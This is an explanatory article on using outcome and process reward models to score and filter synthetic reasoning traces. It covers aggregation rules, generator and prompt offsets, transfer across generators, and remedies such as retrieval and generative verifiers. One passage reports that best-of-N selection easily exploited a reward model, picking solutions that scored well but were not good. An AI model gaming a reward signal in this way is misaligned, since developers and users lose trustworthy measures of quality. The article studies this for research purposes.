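# Reward models as quality filters for synthetic reasoning training data

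## How reward models score and select reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is a language model's written working on a problem, including its answer. Developers use one model, the generator, to write traces, then fine-tune a second model, the student, to reproduce them. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen body of text. When developers have more traces than they want, they often use a reward model to choose among them. The reward model takes in a problem and a trace and outputs a score meant to reflect how good the trace is, and developers keep the traces with the highest scores. Whether this works depends a lot on the reward model's training data, which usually come from one or a few generators, while the traces it has to score may come from others.

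Developers use machine-written traces mainly because of cost. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, call step-by-step working from human annotators prohibitively expensive, while a model can write any amount of it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 examples this way for its reasoning model R1, sampling from an intermediate version of the model. Traces need filtering because, as *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) notes, fine-tuning is highly sensitive to their difficulty and diversity, and adding uncurated ones can make the student model worse.

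### The pipeline, and a small real one

The usual procedure starts with sampling several traces per problem; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 10 to 30 or more as a typical number. If a problem has a reference answer, developers discard the traces that reach a different one, a step called rejection sampling. A reward model then scores the remaining traces, and developers train the student on the best ones.

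Traces that reach the right answer are still worth scoring, partly because their reasoning can be bad. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark that grades mathematical working as well as answers, found that 66 of 996 correct answers (about 7%) looked lucky, with process scores of 3 or below. An answer check also can't choose between correct traces for the same problem, and some tasks have no reference answer.

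*LLMSR@XLLM25* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the third-placed entry in a 2025 competition on structured reasoning, used a reward model to filter a small set of synthetic reasoning traces. The team had 24 labelled examples. They took 7,376 questions from LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles in prose, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the conditions in each question, split the reasoning into statements, and attach evidence and a true-or-false verdict to each statement. Format checks removed broken output and traces with fewer than two reasoning steps, leaving 1,940. A reward model with 3 billion parameters then scored each remaining trace twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. Keeping only traces that scored above zero left between 1,309 and 1,377, depending on whether the team used the first score, the second, or their average.

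The students, all copies of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, did better on the filtered sets. With the averaged score, F1 (an accuracy measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall) rose from 56.87 to 66.71 on question parsing and from 5.20 to 8.98 on overall reasoning. A smaller set beat the larger one that contained it, so the quantity of data can't explain the improvement. But Yuan and colleagues report no student trained on a random subset of the same size, which would isolate the reward model's contribution. The code that accompanies *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* pairs every reward-selected run with a random one for this purpose. The filter also let through at least one clear error. A sample trace with an average score of 2.08, well above the cutoff, marks as true the statement that the group leader knows the most people, even though the evidence in the trace is that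 nothing about the leader follows from the text.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study of mathematical problem-solving, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one to predict whether a solution was correct, using solutions sampled from a generator and labelled by automatically checking their final answers. This method wrongly labels solutions as correct when they reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

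Another common recipe uses preferences. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}),$$

where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reserves the term "outcome reward model" for models that predict correctness, but in looser usage it covers preference models too, since they also give one score to a whole solution. The loss contains only a difference of scores. Add 5 to both and nothing changes, which will matter shortly. It also means that a cut at zero, like the one in the LogiQA pipeline, has no built-in meaning for a model with this sort of training: zero is just wherever the scale happened to settle.

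A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. For a trace with $K$ steps, let $y_i$ be 1 if step $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be the model's predicted probability that it is right. The standard step-level cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

A prediction of 0.9 on a right step costs 0.11. The same 0.9 on a wrong step costs 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal. (Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, print the formula without its leading minus sign; *SPARE* (2025) has it.)

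Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps in 75,000 solutions. The labelers stopped at the first mistake in each solution and produced about 800,000 step labels $y_i$. Wang and colleagues automated the labeling by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step. The step counts as good if any attempt reaches the right answer, so the label depends partly on which model finishes the solution. In a softer version, $y_i$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that a handful of attempts gives only a noisy estimate of that fraction.

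Scoring each step also requires deciding what counts as a step. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Neither rule causes problems when all the solutions come from one generator, or from a family of generators that format solutions the same way. But generators that format solutions differently can split the same argument into four steps or forty.

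### From step scores to one score

To rank traces, developers have to boil the step scores down to one number. The mean, the minimum and the product are all in use, and they can disagree badly. Here are three invented four-step traces:

| Trace | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.98, 0.40, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Y | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
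| Z | 0.98, 0.60, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The mean puts X above Y, because three excellent steps outweigh one doubtful one. The minimum and the product both put Y above X. For Y and Z it is the minimum that stands alone in preferring Y. So the three rules produce three different orders from the same step scores: Z, X, Y for the mean; Y, Z, X for the minimum; Z, Y, X for the product. (A fourth rule, which *VersaPRM* (2025) defines alongside the mean and minimum, takes the score of the last step only. It can't tell X from Z at all.)

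If each $p_i$ is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole trace is right. Lightman and colleagues chose the product for that reason, but found that the choice hardly mattered. When their PRM picked the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They also noticed that the product slightly penalizes solutions with more steps. This penalty can become large, since at 0.95 per step, four steps multiply to 0.81 and forty multiply to 0.13. With one generator writing in one format, most traces for a problem have similar lengths and the effect is small. With two generators, one terse and one long-winded, the product partly measures which one wrote the trace. The minimum has a milder length bias, because a longer trace has more chances to contain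 a low score. The mean avoids this bias but can stay high despite a fatal error if enough harmless steps surround it.

There is no standard way to combine a PRM's step scores into one score for the whole trace. Wang and colleagues use the minimum, and Zhang and colleagues use the product. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that output probabilities and the minimum for those that output unbounded scores. When comparing filtering results across papers, it helps to check first which method each one uses.

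### Four tasks under one name

"The reward model ranks traces well" can mean at least four things, depending on whether the traces answer the same problem and whether the same generator wrote them. A simple way to see why the difference matters is to write a score as a sum:

$$s = q + c_{\text{problem}} + d_{\text{generator}} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $q$ is the quality the developers care about, $c$ is an offset common to all traces for a given problem, and $d$ is an offset common to all traces from a given generator. Real scores won't decompose this neatly, but separating the three terms is useful.

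| | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | Both offsets cancel. Example: choosing the best of several attempts by one model. | $d$ distorts the ranking. Example: choosing which model's solution to keep for each problem. |
| Different problems | $c$ distorts the ranking. Example: the LogiQA pipeline above. | Both distort it. Example: taking the top scorers from a pool that several models filled. |

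The 78.2% result belongs in the top left cell. It is good evidence about that cell and rather weak evidence about the other three.

The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the problem offset $c$ when both responses in every training pair answer the same prompt, because $c$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how this affects data selection. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a set of assistant responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with four responses per prompt. One version learned to match each prompt's average rating, and another learned only the differences within prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the differences-only version ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs in the right order against 75.3%). But when each version picked the top 30%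 of the whole pool, the differences-only version's picks had an average human rating 0.118 points lower.

They also took six released reward models and subtracted from each score an estimate of the prompt's average, which doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank. The ratings of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so these averages carried useful information about which prompts had good responses. The test used general assistant responses, not reasoning traces. A preliminary fine-tuning run on the filtered data found no downstream difference, so the result shows an effect on the quality of the selected responses but not on the models trained on them.

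Pooling completions across prompts also changes which problems end up in the student's training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with five prompts and four completions each. Keeping the best completion per prompt gives one example from every prompt, with scores from 0.6 to 0.9. Keeping the best five overall takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best completion scored 0.6. If the fifth prompt was the hardest, dropping it makes the training set easier.

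The generator offset $d$ is a worse problem than the prompt offset $c$ in one respect. A reward model that learns to predict correctness is trained on absolute labels, which constrain $c$ at least roughly for familiar kinds of problem. But if all the training traces came from a single generator, the data can't constrain $d$ for any other generator, whichever loss the developers used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory doesn't restrict comparisons to a single prompt. Comparisons across prompts would constrain $c$, and by the same argument comparisons across generators would constrain $d$, though developers would have to collect them.

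### Measuring overlap between two sources

When a pool holds traces from two sources, A and B, the overlap between their scores can be measured by the AUC (area under the curve, a name that comes from plots of classifier performance). The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn trace from A scores higher than a randomly drawn trace from B, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when neither source tends to score higher and 1 when every trace from A scores higher than every trace from B.

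If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take invented means of 0.45 and 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10 for both. The fraction is 0.05/0.141, or 0.35, and the AUC is about 0.64. That looks like heavy overlap: B wins more than a third of random match-ups.

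If we pool equal numbers of traces from A and B and keep the top-scoring 10%, the cut-off is about 0.557. 14.2% of A's traces clear it but only 5.8% of B's, so A supplies about 71% of the selected set. If we keep only the top 1%, A's share rises to about 80%, because the relative difference between the two normal distributions is much larger in the upper tail than near the middle.

When two sources' scores differ in spread, the AUC can completely fail to show that one source dominates the selected set. If A and B have the same mean score but standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05, the AUC is exactly 0.5, yet A supplies about 86% of the top tenth because its scores vary more. A also supplies most of the bottom tenth, but the filter discards those traces. Where two generators' scores overlap, as those of DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini do under one process reward model, each generator's share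 of the selected set therefore needs to be counted directly.

These figures do not measure quality. A could have the higher mean because its reasoning is better, because its formatting resembles the reward model's training data, or because its problems were easier. Any of the three could produce the same AUC and the same 71%. Telling them apart requires a measurement independent of the scores, such as human grades or, best of all, the accuracy of student models trained on each set.

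### How much selection can gain

For data selection, the measurement that matters is how much a trace improves a given student, which we call its teaching value, $V$. This depends on the student and may differ from the quality score a grader would give the trace. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, first uses verifiers to remove wrong traces. It then favours correct traces that the student does not yet model well, on the view that a student learns little from a trace it could have written itself.

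How much can a filter raise the average $V$? Put the score in standard units, so that $z = 1$ means one standard deviation above average, and assume that the average teaching value rises in a straight line with $z$. Then

$$E[V \mid z] = \bar{V} + \rho\,\sigma_V\,z,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and teaching value and $\sigma_V$ is the spread of teaching value among the candidates. Average both sides over the traces that survive the cut and write $i$ for their mean $z$:

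$$\text{gain} = \rho \times i \times \sigma_V.$$

Animal breeders use the same formula to predict the results of mating only the best cows, and they call $i$ the selection intensity. It depends only on how selective the filter is. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the better of two traces gives $i = 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 0.56, and keeping the top 1,000 of 59,000, or 1.7%, gives about 2.5.

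With a correlation of 0.2, the better-of-two rule gains 0.11 standard deviations of teaching value and the severe cut gains 0.50. But a more severe cut also increases the loss when the correlation is negative, so at −0.1 the severe cut loses 0.25. A prior answer check may also have removed much of the variation in teaching value, since traces that all reach the right answer probably differ less than unfiltered ones. The formula also treats each trace separately, so a thousand excellent solutions to near-identical problems would score well but teach rather little.

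The correlation that matters is the one across the whole pool being filtered, which depends partly on differences between generators. Sources A and B, for example, have mean scores of 0.45 and 0.40. Suppose scores correlate with teaching value at 0.2 within each source, but A's average teaching value is half a standard deviation lower than B's. The top tenth of the pool would then be about 0.24 standard deviations above the pool's average teaching value, compared with 0.35 for the top tenth of each source taken separately and 0.25 for a random draw from B. If A's average teaching value were instead higher by the same margin, with the same scores and within-source correlations, selecting from the whole pool would gain about 0.45 and beat separate selection.

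## Reward models moved from one generator to another

A reward model trained on one generator's traces may be less accurate at telling good traces from bad when it scores another generator's. This loss of accuracy is separate from any generator offset. Most published experiments measure only the loss of accuracy, because the reward model chooses among responses that all come from one generator it wasn't trained on.

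### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

The early controlled tests used preference models and ordinary assistant text, not reasoning traces. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on pairs of summaries that people had compared. They then machine-translated the source texts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the summary that people preferred. To measure calibration, they converted each pair of scores into a confidence, sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with zero meaning perfect calibration.

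| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The reward model's original accuracy is 72.3%, which is 22.3 points above chance. Translating the prompts lowers accuracy by 2.0 points, while translating the responses lowers it by 6.6 points, nearly a third of the margin above chance, and also makes the model overconfident.

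The prompt result may partly reflect the test's design, because the prompt offset cancels within a pair. Any offset on the responses also cancels, since both summaries in a pair go through the same translator. The 6.6-point loss therefore reflects only worse discrimination between summaries, and the test can't detect whether the reward model also gives lower scores to everything in French.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, at increasing rates. This let them control the size of the shift, though they don't claim that it resembles any real one. As the rate rose, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence. The drop in confidence then caught up, and calibration was better on badly scrambled responses than on clean ones. Results for the translated responses were similar to those for text with about 15% of its words changed, which is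 in the overconfident range. A fluent solution from another generator probably falls in that range too, since it resembles the training data much more than badly scrambled text does.

The same study includes a detector for unfamiliar text. It computes

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

from the two scores in a pair and treats a high value as a warning. With English prompts it separates translated from English summaries with an AUC of 0.73, which is weak for an alarm. It is more interesting as a hint about the generator offset. $S$ is roughly the higher of the two scores with its sign flipped, so an AUC of 0.73 means that translated summaries tend to score lower across the board. Some of that is deserved, because machine translation damages text and a French summary of an English post is an odd reply. Still, in a mixed pool the translated source would lose out, and the pairwise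 accuracies above give no sign of it.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) changed which models wrote the responses, something translation does not really do. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers from several language models and preferences from GPT-4. For a response shift, they kept the validation prompts but generated new answers with two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and GPT-4 compared these answers under the original protocol. For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

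Their main interest was a contest between two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model outputs a score. An implicit one falls out of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its reward for a response is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)},$$

or how much more likely the training has made that response, scaled by a constant $\beta$. The implicit model did worse than the explicit one under both shifts. The two tests use different datasets, though, so they can't confirm LeVine and colleagues' finding that response shift does more harm than prompt shift.

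Lin and colleagues also ran larger tests in which the prompts, generators and judges all changed together, so the effect of new generators can't be isolated. Over nine combinations of base model and training set, the explicit models' accuracy fell by between 3.4 and 14.2 points when they moved from their own validation data to five other datasets. Accuracy on a model's own validation data is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other datasets. With Mistral-7B as the base and UltraFeedback as the training set, the implicit and explicit models scored 81.7% and 81.6% on validation data, then 66.4% and 69.2% on the other datasets. Across all the experiments, the explicit model beat the implicit one in about half the comparisons on familiar data and over 90% on unfamiliar data.

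### Step labels that depend on who finishes the solution

Process reward models can have a further tie to a generator, which comes from their labels. A human verdict on a step shouldn't depend on who would write the next line, but an automatic label records how often a particular model, the completer, can finish the solution from there. For a completer $\pi$, the quantity that this estimates is

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \Pr\left(\pi \text{ reaches the right answer} \mid \text{problem, steps } 1 \ldots t\right).$$

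In reinforcement learning this is the value function of $\pi$. In most of these pipelines the completer is also the generator.

Suppose a trace replaces half a page of algebra with the words "by symmetry, the cross terms vanish", and the claim is true. A strong model continuing from that step gets the right answer 9 times in 10, while a weak model, which can't reconstruct the missing lines, succeeds 2 times in 10. The step is correct in both cases, but its label can be very different, depending on how the developers turn successes into labels.

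Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, proposed a family of labels that runs between the two usual ones. If the completer succeeds with probability $p$, their label is

$$r = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\right).$$

(They derive it from a reinforcement learning objective that penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point.) When $\eta$ is close to zero, $r$ is just the success rate $p$. As $\eta$ grows, $r$ approaches 1 for any step from which success is possible at all. For the symmetry step this gives:

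| Label | Strong completer | Weak completer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Entropy-regularized, $\eta = 2$ | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Entropy-regularized, $\eta = 10$ | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds | 1.00 | 0.97 |

More optimistic labels depend less on which model completed the solution, but they also accept wrong steps that the completer happens to repair. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found many wrong steps from which some completions still succeeded. Optimistic labels also don't help much on hard problems. If the weak model succeeds from a correct step only 1 time in 100, all 16 attempts will fail 85% of the time, and the step will get a label of zero.

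Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to divide the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and call the step good if the ratio is at least 0.8. This raised their model's average score from 73.2 to 75.2 on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The ratio corrects for a completer's general weakness, because a model that succeeds 2 times in 10 both before and after a step gets a ratio of 1. It does not correct for a completer's trouble with a particular style. If the weak model succeeds 5 times in 10 from the line before the symmetry remark and 2 times in 10 after it, the ratio is 0.4 and the remark counts as an error. With the strong model, which succeeds 9 times in 10 from both points, the same remark counts as good.

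A reward model trained on a weak completer's labels and used as a filter will therefore tend to prefer traces that the weak completer could have continued. If a trace's score is its lowest step score, a trace with one compressed step at 0.2 ranks below a plodding trace that never drops below 0.6. That isn't obviously bad when the weak completer is also the student, because a student may not learn much from a step it can't continue from. But that step may also be exactly the one the student needed to learn from, and success rates alone can't show which is the case.

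### Mathematical reward models on new generators

Reward models trained on human step labels have also failed to transfer, so the labels can't be the only cause. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) wanted a process reward model for solutions from Google's PaLM 2. They first trained one on PRM800K, the publicly released human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected for GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, easily exploited this reward model, finding solutions that scored well but weren't good. Snell and colleagues suspected a distribution shift between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's, but they give no figures and didn't test the suspicion. They then generated new labels by having PaLM 2 complete its own solutions 16 times from each step, and the reward model trained on those labels worked.

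If the suspicion is right, the cause must be the text of the solutions, since human labels don't depend on a completer. Their layout is unlikely to be the cause, at least if the failed test used the same prompt as the later experiments. That prompt contained four worked solutions from PRM800K, so PaLM 2 was already following GPT-4's step format.

A second failure in the same study is better documented. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its own wrong answers, and then tried to score the revised solutions with the process reward model they had built for the original PaLM 2. It did worse than an outcome reward model trained on the revision model's own outputs. On the original model's solutions the order was the other way round, with the process model clearly ahead of an outcome model. So the process model's advantage did not survive a fine-tuning run on the generator, let alone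 a change of company. (The revision model also has its earlier attempts in view when it writes, so its solutions may refer back to them. Giving the outcome model those attempts helped it a little.)

PRM800K's human labels were made on GPT-4 solutions, but they evidently carry over to other generators to some extent. Zhao and colleagues list results on ProcessBench, whose solutions GPT-4 didn't write, for two reward models with the same base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on PRM800K averages 56.5, while the one trained on the automatically labelled Math-Shepherd data averages 28.9, despite having more examples. The benchmark favours the PRM800K labels because it scores models on finding the first wrong step, which is what the PRM800K labelers were marking. It also tests ordinary solutions, whereas best-of-N selects for solutions that the reward model overrates. A reward model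 can therefore do reasonably well on ProcessBench and still be easy to exploit.

The most detailed transfer figures come from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with their entropy-regularized labels. They built two training sets, one with a version of Mistral-7B that had extra mathematical training and the other with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Each generator wrote 15 solutions per problem and 16 completions from each step, giving about 260,000 solutions and 1.5 million step labels per set. They trained separate reward models on the two sets, all from Llama-3.1-8B, and used them for best-of-N selection on both the generator that supplied the training data and a different one. The figures below are for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is the share of the generator's errors that selection removed.

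| Reward model's data | Solutions from | One sample | Best of 64 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Instruct | DeepSeek-Instruct | 42.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| Mistral | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2% | 70.4% | 12% |

Selection still helps on the new generators, but the share of errors it removes is about two thirds of the share removed on the reward models' own generators. The drop is larger on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. There, the reward models removed 52% and 44% of errors on their own generators, while the Mistral reward model removed 21% on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL.

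Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward model built on Mistral's attempts gives low scores to steps from which a stronger model could finish the problem but Mistral couldn't, as in the symmetry example. That is plausible, but the new generators are also better at mathematics, and a better model's remaining errors may be harder to fix by selection, because on some problems all 64 of its solutions will be wrong. The natural control was to score DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's solutions with the reward model from DeepSeek data, which the team had already trained, but they don't report this result. A third of the benefit is therefore probably an upper estimate of the loss caused by changing generators on MATH500, and a rough one, because one percentage point there is only five problems.

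The outcome reward model transferred less well than the entropy-regularized process model. Trained on the same Mistral solutions, it raised Mistral's own accuracy on GSM8K from 78.1% to 88.1%. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL gets 88.2% with a single sample. When the outcome model chose among its solutions, accuracy was 89.1% with 8 candidates but fell to 88.1% with 64, no better than picking at random. The process model kept improving over the same range, to 90.7%.

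This decline matters for filtering because it means that the very highest scores are less trustworthy than the merely high ones, and a filter that keeps the top 1% or 2% of a pool takes only the very highest. If score and quality were equally correlated at every score level, choosing the best of 64 would gain more than choosing the best of 8, because the selection is stricter. Running out of problems to fix can make accuracy level off, but it can't make accuracy fall. A milder decline appears in the same study on OpenMath2's solutions, where accuracy with the reward model that used plain success-rate labels peaked at 69.3% with 16 candidates and fell to 68.3% with 64. The problem doesn't require an unfamiliar generator, since the same kind of reward model barely improved accuracy on its home generator, from 50.2% with 4 candidates to 50.9% with 64.

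### Attempts at a remedy

One approach is to show the reward model examples that resemble what it is about to score. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions ("question out-of-distribution") from unfamiliar ways of solving them ("step out-of-distribution"). It illustrates the second problem with a puzzle that gives the pairwise sums of five numbers and asks for the largest of the five. GPT-4o analyses the sums and calculates, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sets up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tries cases and gets the wrong answer.

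RetrievalPRM works in two stages. First, it converts the question into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the most similar questions in a database, and puts them in the reward model's prompt along with their solutions and step labels. Then it searches the solutions to a somewhat larger group of similar questions for steps that resemble the one being judged, and adds those to the prompt too. The search for steps comes second because steps with similar wording can mean different things in different problems. For example, "p" may stand for a prime in one problem and a probability in another.

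On ProcessBench the reward model averaged 59.9 without retrieval, 63.0 with similar steps only, 65.0 with similar questions only, and 65.8 with both. Similar steps are meant to help with unfamiliar solution styles, but they add just 0.8 once similar questions are included. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, they add 2.9. Zhu and colleagues report scores by problem set and not by generator, so it isn't clear that even this gain has to do with who wrote the solutions. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the database holds PRM800K and Math-Shepherd solutions, and a step in a new generator's style therefore retrieves the closest step that older generators wrote.

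Zhao and colleagues' reward model, GenPRM, reasons before it gives a score. For each step, it writes an analysis, writes a short program to check the step, reads the program's output, and then answers yes or no. The score is the probability of "yes". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated all of GenPRM's training solutions, for 7,500 problems. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, generated the completions used for the labels.

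Two parts of this design should help with transfer. The first is that the reward model works through the algebra, so it should depend less on how the solution looks. Reasoning produces a large gain on ProcessBench, where GenPRM at 7 billion parameters averages 75.2, against 60.0 for a model trained on the same data to answer yes or no directly. The second is a filter on the training labels. A larger model, QwQ-32B, judged every solution independently, and Zhao and colleagues discarded any solution where its verdict on a step disagreed with the completion-based label. This removed about 51% of the data. If a step was correct but too compressed for the completer to continue from, the verdict and the label would disagree, and the solution would be discarded. The remaining labels therefore depend less on the completer, but the reward model also gets little practice on such steps.

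Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM on a model from another company, Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used it for best-of-N selection and report that it generalizes well. They also gave its written criticisms back to the generator for revision. Averaged over four mathematical benchmarks, three rounds of revision raised Gemma 3 by 6.5 points, from 48.9% to 55.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which generated the training solutions, rose by 5.1 points, from 42.4% to 47.5%. However, Gemma 3 is also better at using criticism, including its own. Revising without GenPRM raised it to 50.8%, while Qwen fell to 41.4%. Compared with self-criticism, GenPRM therefore adds 4.6 points for Gemma 3 and 6.1 for Qwen, a larger benefit for the generator whose solutions it was trained on. By either measure, most of the benefit transfers, which is a better result than the scoring models achieved in the previous experiments.

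The obvious remedy is to train on many generators at once. Lin and colleagues' results allow a rough look at this, although they weren't testing it. They trained Gemma-2B reward models on three preference datasets. UltraFeedback has answers from several language models, HH-RLHF has answers from Anthropic's Claude alone, and Arena has pairs of answers from competing chatbots. These are the explicit models' accuracies on test data that none of the three training sets includes:

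| Training set | Comparisons | WebGPT | Summaries | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | 62.2% | 62.5% | 69.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 59.5% | 55.2% | 68.9% |
| Arena | 22,000 | 59.1% | 58.7% | 67.8% |

UltraFeedback comes first every time. It also comes first on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test suite for reward models, with 83.0% against 70.3% for HH-RLHF and 62.0% for Arena. But UltraFeedback is also by far the largest set, so its lead may reflect size rather than variety. Arena also mixes generators, and it beats the single-generator HH-RLHF only on summaries. A clean test would hold the number of examples fixed and vary the number of generators. Zhang and colleagues could have run one with their matching sets of Mistral and DeepSeek solutions, but they kept the sets separate.

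Mixing generators could also backfire if each one completes its own solutions, because steps from Mistral and DeepSeek would then be labeled with each model's own success rates. A reward model could lower its training loss by identifying the generator from its style and predicting how often that generator succeeds. It would in effect learn a generator offset from data meant to remove it. Using one completer for all generators avoids this but makes every label depend on that completer.

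### From choosing answers to choosing training data

Nearly all of the mathematical evidence so far concerns choosing among several attempts by one model at one problem, where the generator offset cancels. Good best-of-N results on each of two generators therefore support ranking each generator's traces separately, but not pooling the traces and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

Even then, best-of-N accuracy measures a skill that a filter may not need. OpenMath2's rise from 66.2% to 70.4% comes entirely from avoiding solutions with wrong answers. When developers have reference answers, rejection sampling already removes those solutions, and best-of-N accuracy doesn't measure how well a reward model chooses among the traces that remain.

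ProcessBench is somewhat closer to the filtering task because it reports separately how often a reward model finds the error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a flawless one. Its headline score, the harmonic mean of the two rates, can hide a tradeoff that matters for filtering. On Omni-MATH, RetrievalPRM scores 57.3 and the Qwen model trained on plain PRM800K scores 44.3. RetrievalPRM finds the error in 52.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 29.8% for the Qwen model, but it passes only 62.7% of flawless ones, compared with 86.3%.

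Suppose now that an answer check has already run and that 7% of the remaining traces have bad reasoning, about the rate of lucky answers in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*. Using the Omni-MATH rates, RetrievalPRM would keep 62% of the traces, and 5.4% of those would be bad. The plain model would keep 85%, of which 5.8% would be bad. So the reward model with the much better benchmark score produces a barely cleaner training set and discards more than twice as many traces. (The calculation is a little unfair to both. The benchmark counts an error as found only if the reward model identifies the exact step, while a filter benefits from an alarm anywhere.)

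There are two small pieces of evidence about the effect on a student. Zhang and colleagues had each generator write 16 solutions per question, then fine-tuned it on the ones the reward model scored highest for each question. With entropy-regularized labels, Mistral's accuracy on the full MATH test rose from 28.6% to 32.5% and DeepSeek-Instruct's from 42.8% to 44.7%. Selecting the best of 16 solutions at test time produced much larger gains, about 10 points for both models on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a student on randomly chosen solutions for comparison, so some of the fine-tuning gain may not come from the reward model.

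The comparison between reward models is more informative because only the scores differ. Zhang and colleagues trained students with three kinds of step label, on two generators, and tested them on two benchmarks. In three of the four combinations of generator and benchmark, the students rank in the same order as the reward models do in best-of-16 selection. In the fourth, two reward models that differ by 0.1 points swap places. Many of these differences are about a point or less, so one case would be weak evidence, but together the four suggest that choosing answers and choosing training data draw on the same ability. This evidence covers reward models used on the generator they were trained on, with an unfiltered mix of right and wrong answers to choose from. The study did not fine-tune any students on solutions from a generator that was unfamiliar to the reward model.

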